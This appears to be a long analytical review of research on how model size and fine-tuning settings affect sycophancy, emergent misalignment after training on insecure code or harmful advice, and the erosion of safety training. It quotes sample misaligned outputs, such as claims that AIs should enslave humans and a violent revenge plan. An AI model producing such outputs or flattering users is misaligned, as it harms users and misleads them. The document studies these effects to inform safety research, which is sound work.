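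In real runs, KL divergence indicates the amount of optimisation better than β does, but the source of the reward also matters. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias towards agreement to human raters who prefer answers that take their side. Optimisation can amplify that bias but doesn't create it. A checker that correctly marks mathematics or code doesn't have this bias, so a thousand training steps against it and a thousand against a human-preference reward model aren't equivalent for sycophancy.

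The Tülu 3 and Qwen3 reports describe different sources of preference training. GPT-4o labeled the preference data for Tülu 3, rating answers for truthfulness and honesty as well as helpfulness. The large Qwen3 models had some training on human preferences, while the small ones were trained to imitate a teacher model that had already received this training.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement on a substantial share of benchmark prompts, and that this bias predicted the direction of the change in behavior. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. Researchers could also use the paper's condition to diagnose a size trend. By measuring p and the rewards for agreeing and corrective answers at each size, they could see whether the trend came from the starting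 models' knowledge or from the reward.

### The case for testing released models

Released models are the ones people talk to. If Qwen3-8B flatters users more than Qwen3-32B does, that matters to a company choosing between them, whether the cause is size, distillation or something else. Retraining both with the same recipe would better isolate the effect of size, but it would measure sycophancy in models that nobody uses.

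Controlled experiments on large models are also expensive. The hardware and running times that Lambert and colleagues report imply that the three stages of post-training took about 800 GPU hours at 8B and 7,300 at 70B, and that reinforcement learning alone took nearly 12,000 at 405B. Testing every combination of three learning rates and three KL penalties in the reinforcement learning stage would take about 4,700 GPU hours at 8B, 26,000 at 70B and over 100,000 at 405B. Few academic groups could afford the 405B experiment.

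A plot of released models therefore shows which of them are more sycophantic as shipped. It can also help predict how sycophantic the same developer's next large model will be, provided the developer keeps changing post-training with size in the same way. It does not reliably show how enlarging a model would affect sycophancy if its post-training stayed fixed.

Some model families, such as Tülu 3, are released with the checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO as well as the final models, so outside researchers can test for sycophancy at each stage and size without training anything. If the size trend is similar at all three stages, differences in the later stages are unlikely to have produced it. If the trend appears only after DPO, DPO's learning rate and preference data are the first things to check.

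## Emergent misalignment: does it grow with model size or with training past the task?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In most studies of it, researchers fine-tune every model themselves on the same data, which gives them more control than comparing released chat models. But they still choose the learning rate and the number of steps, and those choices may account for some of the increase in misalignment with model size that several studies report.

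### Insecure code and the claim about size

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as asserting that AIs should enslave humans, giving blatantly illegal advice or praising Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

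Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states in its supplement that emergent misalignment is consistently stronger in larger and more capable models. The rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, and almost zero in GPT-4o-mini. It was also higher in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini, and higher in OpenAI's large models than in smaller open ones. The paper also argues that inferring malicious intent from examples of code and then applying it elsewhere is fairly advanced behavior that would be surprising in a weak model.

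That argument concerns capability, which usually rises with size but also depends on training. Comparisons between OpenAI's models have a similar limitation, because OpenAI has not published their sizes and the models may also differ in pretraining and post-training.

Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5B to 32B parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Misalignment rose weakly with size in the Qwen and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When they trained all the weights of a 14B Qwen model, up to 36% of its answers were misaligned after one epoch. A 12B Gemma model needed three epochs to reach 10%. These two models are almost the same size, so factors other than size can greatly change the effect of a given number of epochs.

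### Thirteen models, one number of steps

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested a much wider range of sizes. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4B to 671B parameters, and GPT-4o. Each open model trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples, in batches of 128, which takes about 40 steps. They used LoRA with the same rank, 32, at every size. (The rank is the inner dimension of the small added matrices, so it limits how complicated a change to the weights can be.)

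To test for misalignment, each model completed 240 sentences, three times each. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

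Schreiber and Goldstein trained a secure-code version of every model, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. Their main result for each model is the average score of the secure version minus that of the insecure version. A gap of 2 means that insecure code lowered alignment by two points more than secure code did. They ran the whole procedure twice on most of the open models, with different random seeds:

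| Model | Parameters | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 | Last safe step | Task progress at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | 36 (run 2) | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| GPT-4o | about 200B (estimate) | 2.38 | | no checkpoints | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | | |
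| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 28 (run 2) | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | | |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 32 (run 2) | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | not available | | |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | | |

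The last safe step is the latest checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one. The last two columns cover only runs that ended with significant misalignment.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly misaligned in both runs. Across all 13 models, the gap correlated with size at r = 0.67 (p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size strongly predicts how severe emergent misalignment is, and suggest a threshold around 200B parameters.

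The paper says only that learning rates were set for each model "using established scaling heuristics". Neither the main text nor the appendices name the heuristic or list the rates. Every model was trained for the same number of steps, but the size of each update may have differed, and readers can't tell whether the updates got larger or smaller as models grew. If the rates fell with model size, as they often do, the larger models became more misaligned despite smaller updates, and the true effect of size could be stronger than it looks. Part of the trend could also have come from rates that were too high for the largest models.

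Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which lets users change the learning rate but not other settings that might matter, such as the batch size. The correlation therefore includes a model whose training settings are partly unknown and whose size is an estimate. GPT-4o's gap is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 2.38 points on the ten-point scale in one place and as 13.4 points out of 100 on the same benchmark in another, which would be 1.34 on the ten-point scale.

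### How much of the correlation comes from four models

Three open models and GPT-4o have 200B parameters or more, and Schreiber and Goldstein say that the models above 200B drive the correlation. They don't report the correlation without these models, but it can be calculated from their table. Averaging the two runs for each of the nine smaller models and correlating those averages with model size gives r = 0.32. The 95% interval is wide, from about −0.44 to 0.81, because there are only nine models.

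This is a recalculation, not a published result. The same method gives 0.79 for all 13 models instead of the published 0.67, so Schreiber and Goldstein must have used a somewhat different method. Either way, the data provide little evidence about the effect of size below 200B.

Schreiber and Goldstein write that their sample is too small for firm causal claims, that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could account for the correlation, and that differences between model families could be confounded with size. They also accept that the relationship depends on including the models above 200B and may not be continuous. They don't list the fixed number of steps or the varying learning rates among these caveats.

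The 200B threshold also depends on one borderline p-value. Llama-3.1-70B had an average gap of 1.5, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.1, but it doesn't count as consistently misaligned because its first run, with a gap of 0.99, had a p-value of 0.051. Qwen3-235B's first run had a similar gap of 1.02 but a p-value below 0.001, so its scores must have been less noisy. A few more completions from the Llama model could have moved the threshold down to 70B.

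The threshold also does not apply to every kind of harm. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Training on insecure code significantly lowered scores on TruthfulQA in 13 runs and on the alignment test in 7. The 13 include both runs of Llama-3.1-8B and one run of its chat version.

Models of the same size differed a lot. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.7, compared with 1.8 for its base version. Among the 70B Llama models, the base model had a gap of 1.5 and the later chat model had a gap of about zero. These differences of 1.5 to 1.9 points are larger than most differences between sizes in the table. Post-training clearly matters, but its effect went in opposite directions in these two families.

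The largest open models also have a different architecture from many of the smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, and Schreiber and Goldstein count all their parameters. If they counted only the parameters used for each token, Qwen3-235B would have 22B, fewer than the 70B Llama models.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, excludes mixture-of-experts models. Its stated reason is that applying LoRA to their experts differs from applying it to an ordinary network, which makes the results hard to compare. The exclusion avoids that problem but also removes the sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein found the largest effect. Four of the benchmark's eight models were chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The other four, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and two Gemma models, were added to compare sizes within families.

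### Conflicting results below 32B

Schreiber and Goldstein discuss a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues, who tested models from 1B to 32B and found the opposite trend, with larger models less misaligned (correlation −0.63). The correlation was not significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only 49% statistical power, or about an even chance of detecting a real effect. Misalignment was low in all of the models. This is consistent with a threshold above 200B, as Schreiber and Goldstein think, but also with size having no effect.

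Chua and colleagues (2025) found that after training on bad medical advice, about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with 0 to 9% of Qwen3-8B's. But the 8B model was post-trained by distillation and the 32B model was not, so the difference may come from their post-training rather than their size.

When Chua and colleagues used insecure code instead of medical data, Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment. Comparing these two models on code alone therefore could not have shown that misalignment grew with size.

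### Did the large models train for too long?

Schreiber and Goldstein mainly argue that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned the task. If they are right, this could also have produced their size trend. Larger models often learn a task in fewer steps, and since every model was trained for 40 steps, the larger ones would have spent more of the run training past that point.

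One can write this explanation as a formula. Let t(N) be the step at which a model with N parameters has learned to write insecure code, and let M(N, s) be its misalignment after s steps. If only the extra training matters, then

$$M(N, s) = g\big(s - t(N)\big)$$

where g is the same rising function for every model. A model that learned the task at step 8 would have 32 extra steps by the end of the run, and one that learned it at step 32 would have 8. The first would end up more misaligned, but both would look the same after equal amounts of extra training. If size has an effect of its own, the larger model would still be worse at that point.

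DeepSeek-V3.1 fits the explanation well. In one run, it had learned 93% of the task by step 8, when its alignment gap was still near zero, and the gap grew sharply over the remaining 32 steps. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base stayed safe until steps 28 and 32, which left less time for misalignment to develop.

But this reading of the safe steps has several problems. The 671B base model stayed safe until step 36 in the run where it became misaligned, although it is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1. In one run, Qwen3-235B had learned only 75% of the task at its last safe step, so training past the task can't be the whole cause. The paper also reports task progress only at the last safe step, so Qwen3-30B-Base, which had learned all of the task by step 32, may have learned it by step 8 and then trained for 24 more steps without becoming misaligned.

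The definition of "safe" could also make weak effects seem to start later than they did. A checkpoint counts as safe if the p-value for the gap is 0.05 or higher. Suppose the gap starts to grow at step 8 in two models, but grows four times as fast in one of them. It will become significant much sooner in that model, even though misalignment began at the same time in both. DeepSeek-V3.1 had by far the largest gaps, so its misalignment may seem to start early partly because of the size of the effect.

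### Comparing the models at equal task progress

Task progress offers a way to compare models that learn at different speeds. Schreiber and Goldstein calculate it from a code-security score S, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}} \times 100$$

At 90% progress, the size trend largely disappears. Of the seven runs that ended with significant misalignment, only one run of Qwen3-235B and one of Llama-3.1-70B had passed their last safe step by then. Both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 and the run of its base version were still safe, but by the end of training DeepSeek-V3.1 was far more misaligned than any other model. Most of the size trend on insecure code therefore arises late in training.

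This does not settle whether larger models are more vulnerable. They may have deteriorated more because they had more extra steps, or because each extra step did them more harm. To find out which, Schreiber and Goldstein would need to give the smaller models as many steps after learning the task as the larger models had, which could mean training some of them for 60 or 80 steps in total.

Results from longer runs are limited. When Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code for more than one epoch, the probability it gave to misaligned options levelled off. The 12B Gemma model became noticeably misaligned only after three epochs, but it was trained on bad advice instead of code.

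Matching models by task progress is also imperfect, because the formula measures each model against its own end point. In an invented example, a large model's security score falls from 90 to 10 during training, and a small model's falls from 90 to 60. Both end at 100% task progress, but the small model has learned much less. At 50% progress, the large model has a score of 50, which the small model never reaches. It would be fairer to compare the models at the same raw score, or to exclude models that never reach it.

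### One lower learning rate for GPT-4o

OpenAI does not give outside users intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early. They lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The alignment gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task.

GPT-4o had the second-largest gap of the 13 models at the default rate, but at the lower rate it would rank sixth, below Qwen's 30B base model. So the rate changed GPT-4o's apparent vulnerability more than most of the differences in size did, though it hardly affected what the model learned about insecure code.

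The result doesn't show that the correlation with size would vanish under better settings. Substituting the lower figure for GPT-4o would leave the correlation strong, because the two DeepSeek models strongly influence it. The result also comes from a single lower rate, and nobody knows what the same reduction would do to the other models. If they all improved by about three quarters, their order would stay the same and the differences between them would shrink.

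A fair test would try a range of learning rates for each model and compare the results at the same task performance. For GPT-4o, two learning rates gave nearly equal task performance but very different levels of misalignment, so the learning rate could still affect a comparison matched only on task performance.

### A stronger trend on medical data

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on the 12 open models, using reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. All 12 became significantly misaligned, and the correlation between misalignment and model size rose to 0.90 (p < 0.001).

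The timing is harder to reconcile with the overtraining explanation. Eleven of the models had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. The step did not obviously depend on model size. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 were both safe until step 3. All the models trained for about the same number of steps after misalignment appeared, yet the larger ones ended up worse. I think this is better evidence for an effect of size than the original result on code.

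This evidence is still confounded. The learning rates again came from the unnamed heuristic, and 36 more steps can produce different amounts of learning in different models. By its last safe step, DeepSeek-V3.1 had completed 53% of its eventual fall in training loss, compared with 5% for Llama-3.1-70B. The benchmark also asks about harm and human safety, which overlap with dangerous medical advice. A model that had learned more thoroughly to give such advice would score worse even if the harmful behavior had not spread to unrelated topics.

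Schreiber and Goldstein say that misalignment emerges at 93% progress on code and at 38.6% on medical advice. The first figure measures task progress and the second measures progress in training loss, so they aren't directly comparable. The safe steps are comparable, and they also support an earlier onset on medical advice, where they come no later than step 4, compared with between steps 8 and 36 on code.

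### Training loss as another basis for matching

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, point out that many claims about which data cause the most misalignment overlook simple settings such as the learning rate. They asked whether misalignment depends mainly on how well a model has learned its training data. In most model and dataset combinations they tested, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell.

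*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* then varied the learning-rate schedule while keeping the model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) and the data (risky financial advice) fixed. It tested 29 schedules, according to its conference abstract. Some followed a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after warmups of 5, 30 or 80 steps. Others moved the learning rate up and down repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. Such a pair would show that a schedule could teach the task while avoiding some of the misalignment. The largest alignment advantage they found was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harmful topics, about 4 points on 200 general questions, and 16 to 17 points on the 24 questions from earlier work. They attribute the larger gap on the 24 questions to the small number of questions.

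On this evidence, the schedule matters mainly through how far it lowers the loss. Training loss, which researchers already record, could therefore be a good basis for comparing sizes. But the schedules were tested on only one model. A large and a small model at the same loss could still differ in misalignment, and comparisons across sizes are needed to test this.

Researchers can match models on final loss, which would compare similar levels of skill, or on the fall in loss during fine-tuning, which would compare similar amounts of learning. The two can differ because larger models usually predict text better, so they may start fine-tuning at a lower loss. In an invented example, a 70B model starts at 0.9 and an 8B model starts at 1.2. At a loss of 0.8, the larger model has improved by 0.1 and the smaller one by 0.4.

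Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a possible reason why lower loss tends to come with broad misalignment. A model can learn to give bad advice in one domain through a change that makes it misaligned in general or through one that affects only that domain. They found that the general change achieves lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances of the model. Training that keeps lowering the loss would therefore favor the general change.

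But they also found that a model can learn the narrow change if the training objective penalises KL divergence. So researchers who used such a penalty could see much less emergent misalignment at every size, and a different trend with size if the penalty's strength suited some models better than others.

### The rank of the LoRA update

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code with 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased, but misalignment rose at first, peaked at a rank of about 50, and then fell.

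Cundy's explanation is that a small update has too little capacity to teach a new skill, so it amplifies a personality the model can already express. A very small update can do neither, and a large one can teach the skill directly. If Cundy is right, misalignment would depend on how restrictive the update is for a particular model.

That would matter for Schreiber and Goldstein's fixed rank of 32. For a square weight matrix with d rows and columns, LoRA of rank r trains 2rd numbers in place of d². The share is

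$$\frac{2rd}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d}$$

At rank 32, this is 1.6% when d is 4,096 and 0.4% when d is 16,384. By this measure, the same rank restricts a wider model more. Whether that makes large models more or less prone to misalignment depends on where the peak lies at each size, and Cundy tested only one size.

The peak may not be reliable. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions produced most of the effect. Models with lower loss also tended to answer with snippets of code, which generally received lower coherence scores. Only coherent answers could count as misaligned, so that filter may explain part of the fall at high ranks. Cundy also had to store the model at lower numerical precision for ranks above 192, so precision changed along with rank.

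### Task skill without any change in size

Large models may also be more vulnerable because they start out better at the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) could test this without changing model size. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on six artificial tasks, each with two possible kinds of answer. They then trained it to give the first kind, which they labelled aligned, and fine-tuned it on the second kind in a single domain.

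The better the model had learned a task beforehand, the further the second kind of answer spread to other domains. Size can't explain this, because the model was the same throughout. A correlation between size and emergent misalignment could therefore come partly from differences in skill, which also depend on how much relevant text a model saw in pretraining. The experiment used only six artificial tasks and no harmful content, so the result may not carry over to large models trained on insecure code.

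### How much does early stopping prevent?

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping as a remedy. In five of the seven misaligned runs on code, a safe checkpoint had at least 90% task progress, and the average over all seven was 93%. If early stopping worked equally well at every model size, the size trend would matter less to developers because they could stop in time.

Betley and colleagues had looked at the same question and were more doubtful. They saved checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. The code the two groups wrote had begun to differ earlier, but their task performance kept improving after step 40. Stopping there would have lost some of that improvement, and they conclude that simple interventions like this are unlikely to be enough.

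The two step counts are hard to compare because Schreiber and Goldstein's whole run lasted about 40 steps. Runs took about 300 steps in Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiments, which followed Betley and colleagues' general setup. If Betley and colleagues' runs were about that long, misalignment appeared roughly an eighth of the way through them. The two teams also used different models and measures of misalignment, so their findings may not conflict.

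A defence against emergent misalignment can also stop working with more training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts changes to internal features linked to misalignment, which worked well for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned with further training. For the longer runs, the paper used a constant learning rate of 3.75e-5 instead of one that fell linearly from 7.5e-5 to zero. Both average the same rate over the first epoch, so the amount of training in that epoch should be roughly comparable. A team that tested this kind of defence at several model sizes for only one epoch could conclude that it prevents misalignment when it only delays it, and the length of the delay might vary with size.

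Early stopping may hide misalignment as well as prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models hostile system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the 36% for the version trained on secure code than to the 74% for the fully trained one.

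By contrast, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B was misaligned 43 to 48% of the time under several hostile prompts. The rate was 52 to 53% after full training and 21 to 27% after training on secure code. Both early-stopped models had appeared safe on ordinary prompts.

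## How firmly safety training holds: pretraining amount against fine-tuning amount

Studies of emergent misalignment measure how much harmful behavior a little fine-tuning can add. Fine-tuning can also remove safe behavior, such as refusing to help with crimes. If larger models, or models pretrained on more text, lose that behavior more easily, then safety training has to get stronger as developers scale up. To find out, researchers have to vary the amount of pretraining while keeping the fine-tuning the same, and both are harder than they sound.

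### Three meanings of scale

A model's scale can mean its number of parameters, its number of pretraining tokens, or its pretraining compute, which is roughly six times the product of the two. If a developer doubles the parameters and keeps the number of tokens fixed, compute doubles and the ratio of tokens to parameters halves. If compute is kept fixed instead, the number of tokens halves and the ratio falls to a quarter. If the ratio is kept fixed, the number of tokens doubles and compute quadruples. A plot that shows only parameter count on its horizontal axis would not distinguish these three cases.

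Developers now go far beyond the 20 or so tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues' law recommends. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, give two of Meta's Llama models as examples, and run their own experiments on OLMo, a family of open research models. The last two columns follow from the sizes and token counts:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute, FLOPs |
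|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, earlier checkpoint | 1B | 2.3 trillion | 2,300 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| OLMo-1B, later checkpoint | 1B | 3 trillion | 3,000 | 1.8 × 10²² |
| OLMo-7B | 7B | 3 trillion | 430 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Llama-2-7B | 7B | 1.8 trillion | 260 | 7.6 × 10²² |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |

After 3 trillion tokens each, the 7B OLMo model has had seven times as much training compute as the 1B model but a seventh as many tokens per parameter. Which has had more pretraining depends on whether we measure it by compute or by tokens per parameter.

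Researchers who can't afford to pretrain their own models usually compare either the sizes in a released family or the checkpoints from one pretraining run. Comparing checkpoints has the big advantage of holding the number of parameters fixed, but tokens and compute still rise together, so their effects can't be separated.

### Springing back to pretrained behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues used both designs in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They claim that language models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning, further training on a small amount of data tends to send them back towards their pretrained behavior. They also claim that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

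Part of their case is theoretical. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they measure how well a model fits a dataset by how far it can compress it. They consider a model trained on three datasets together: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and a tiny one that represents later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of the pretraining set divided by that of the alignment set, and l the size of the tiny set divided by that of the alignment set. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data. Their theorem says that

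$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is a million times larger than the alignment set, a little new data spoils the fit to the alignment data something like a million times faster. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in a row, where the same pull stretches the weak spring a lot and the stiff one hardly at all.

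The theorem gives a reason to expect an effect of pretraining data, since more of it raises k. It gives much less reason to expect an effect of model size, because the number of parameters doesn't appear in the result. It also treats the three datasets as one pool, but real developers train on them one after another. How much the last dataset counts then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which aren't in the formula. Ji and colleagues name a different weak point, their assumption about how probability spreads over possible texts.

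### What Ji and colleagues measured

Their first experiment tests whether it is easier to move a model forwards or backwards along a fine-tuning run. They fine-tuned a pretrained model for one epoch, saved it at three equally spaced points, and had each saved version answer held-out prompts. Then they trained an earlier version on a later one's answers (forwards), and the later one on the earlier one's answers (backwards). Going backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so part of the gap could come from earlier versions writing more predictable text.

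Ji and colleagues used a different measure in their experiments on scale. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and tracked how far the score fell. In one task, the models continued film reviews from the first few tokens, and the score was the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive. In the other, the models answered questions that could invite harmful replies, and a separate model scored the answers for safety.

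With Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, more positive training gave a better score at first but a worse one after training on negative examples. The same procedure was repeated on Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters to test size, and on TinyLlama, a small open model, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens to test pretraining. In both comparisons, the score of models with more parameters or more pretraining fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared on film reviews when the order of positive and negative data was swapped (tested only across model sizes), when DPO was used for the second stage, and with TinyLlama checkpoints from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens. A 72B Qwen model also sprang back, but this shows only that the effect still exists at that size.

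The paper doesn't give the learning rate, but training logs that the user Gaie uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, appear to come from these experiments. They show one epoch at a constant rate of 1e-5 for the TinyLlama checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens, for later checkpoints, and for the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models. So this looks like a fixed-recipe comparison. O'Neill and colleagues' results make that less worrying, but a rate that suits every size by the end of a run can still change some models faster at the start, where Ji and colleagues see the effect. For film reviews, the logs show at least eight examples per update, so training on 100 negative reviews takes at most 13 updates.

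### A faster fall without any spring

Faster at first and slower later is also what one would see if larger models simply learned faster from whatever came next. Suppose that the share of positive reviews after n negative examples is

$$S(n) = 10 + 80\,e^{-rn}$$

so that it starts at 90% and settles at 10%, and r sets the speed. Let r be 0.002 for a small model and 0.006 for a large one.

| Invented share of positive reviews, % | Start | 100 examples | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
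|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 90 | 75 | 64 | 39 | 21 | 11 |
| Large model | 90 | 54 | 34 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

The large model drops 36 points in the first 100 examples, and the small one drops 15. After 500 examples, the large model can fall only 4 more points while the small model can fall 29, so the small model falls faster from then on. The formula has no term for pretraining. If r is proportional to the learning rate, tripling the small model's learning rate makes the two curves identical.

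The swapped experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that larger models just learn faster. They also moved back faster after negative training, but fast learners would move faster in both directions. A score that runs from negative to positive also can't distinguish a model that is returning to its pretrained behavior from one that is learning to write negative reviews. KL divergence from the original pretrained model would distinguish them, because it should shrink if the model is returning to that behavior and could grow if it is learning to write negative reviews.

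This explanation doesn't account for why the models with more positive training ended up lower. Under the invented formula, a model that starts higher and learns at the same speed always stays higher. The extra training somehow made the models easier to train in the opposite direction. This could be the elasticity that Ji and colleagues propose, or the models could have become better at writing reviews in general and then needed fewer examples to change the tone.

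It is also hard to judge how reliable the size trend is. Ji and colleagues use shaded bands in their plots to show the spread across different amounts of positive data, not across repeated runs, and they leave measuring the effect of size to future work.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Springer and colleagues studied how fine-tuning damages what a model learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on datasets that included conversations Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned model didn't. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, which put it at the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion. They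 call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

A badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the decline, at least not in any simple way, because the rate was tuned separately at each checkpoint. Results were averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

But the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more tokens and also ended pretraining at a lower learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues' objection to mid-run results applies here, and probably to the TinyLlama comparison too, since those checkpoints also come from one run.

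Springer and colleagues point out this confound and remove it in a second set of experiments. They pretrained their own models, with 15M to 90M parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Their main results are for the 30M-parameter models, for which 128 billion tokens is over 4,000 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on six tasks and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better) on both the new task and general web text like that used in pretraining.

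### Fixed and tuned learning rates

At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the rise in perplexity on web text grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. Early on, the base model improved faster than this damage grew, so more pretraining still lowered perplexity after fine-tuning. Later, the damage grew faster than the base model improved, and perplexity after fine-tuning rose again, forming a U shape. At higher learning rates, this reversal came after fewer pretraining tokens, and high enough rates produced a U shape on the new task too.

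A researcher who used one fixed rate could therefore find that more pretraining helps, hurts or does both in turn. So Springer and colleagues also searched for the rate that gave the best result on the new task at each amount of pretraining. Some of the decline survived:

| Fine-tuning task | New task gets worse with long pretraining? | Web text gets worse? |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | no | yes |
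| Python code | no | yes |
| Questions about social situations | no | no |
| Sentiment of film reviews | no | yes |
| Whether one sentence implies another | yes | yes |
| Type of question | yes | no |

Tuning the learning rate prevented the decline on the new task in four of six cases, but on web text in only two. This makes sense because the search selected the rate only by performance on the new task, and the best rate for that task may damage performance on everything else.

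Springer and colleagues explain the three outcomes by how fast the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, smaller updates make up for the greater sensitivity and nothing gets worse. If it falls slowly, the model can still do well on the new task while its general ability declines. If it doesn't fall at all, both get worse. Choosing a rate below the best one delays the damage, but the model learns the new task less well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) has since examined the learning rate's role in this effect.

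They also give a theoretical reason for the sensitivity, in a simple two-layer linear network. Such a network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the number of inputs, and γ the size of random noise that one adds to every weight after pretraining (unrelated to the γ in Ji and colleagues' theorem). Learning the nth feature then changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

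$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

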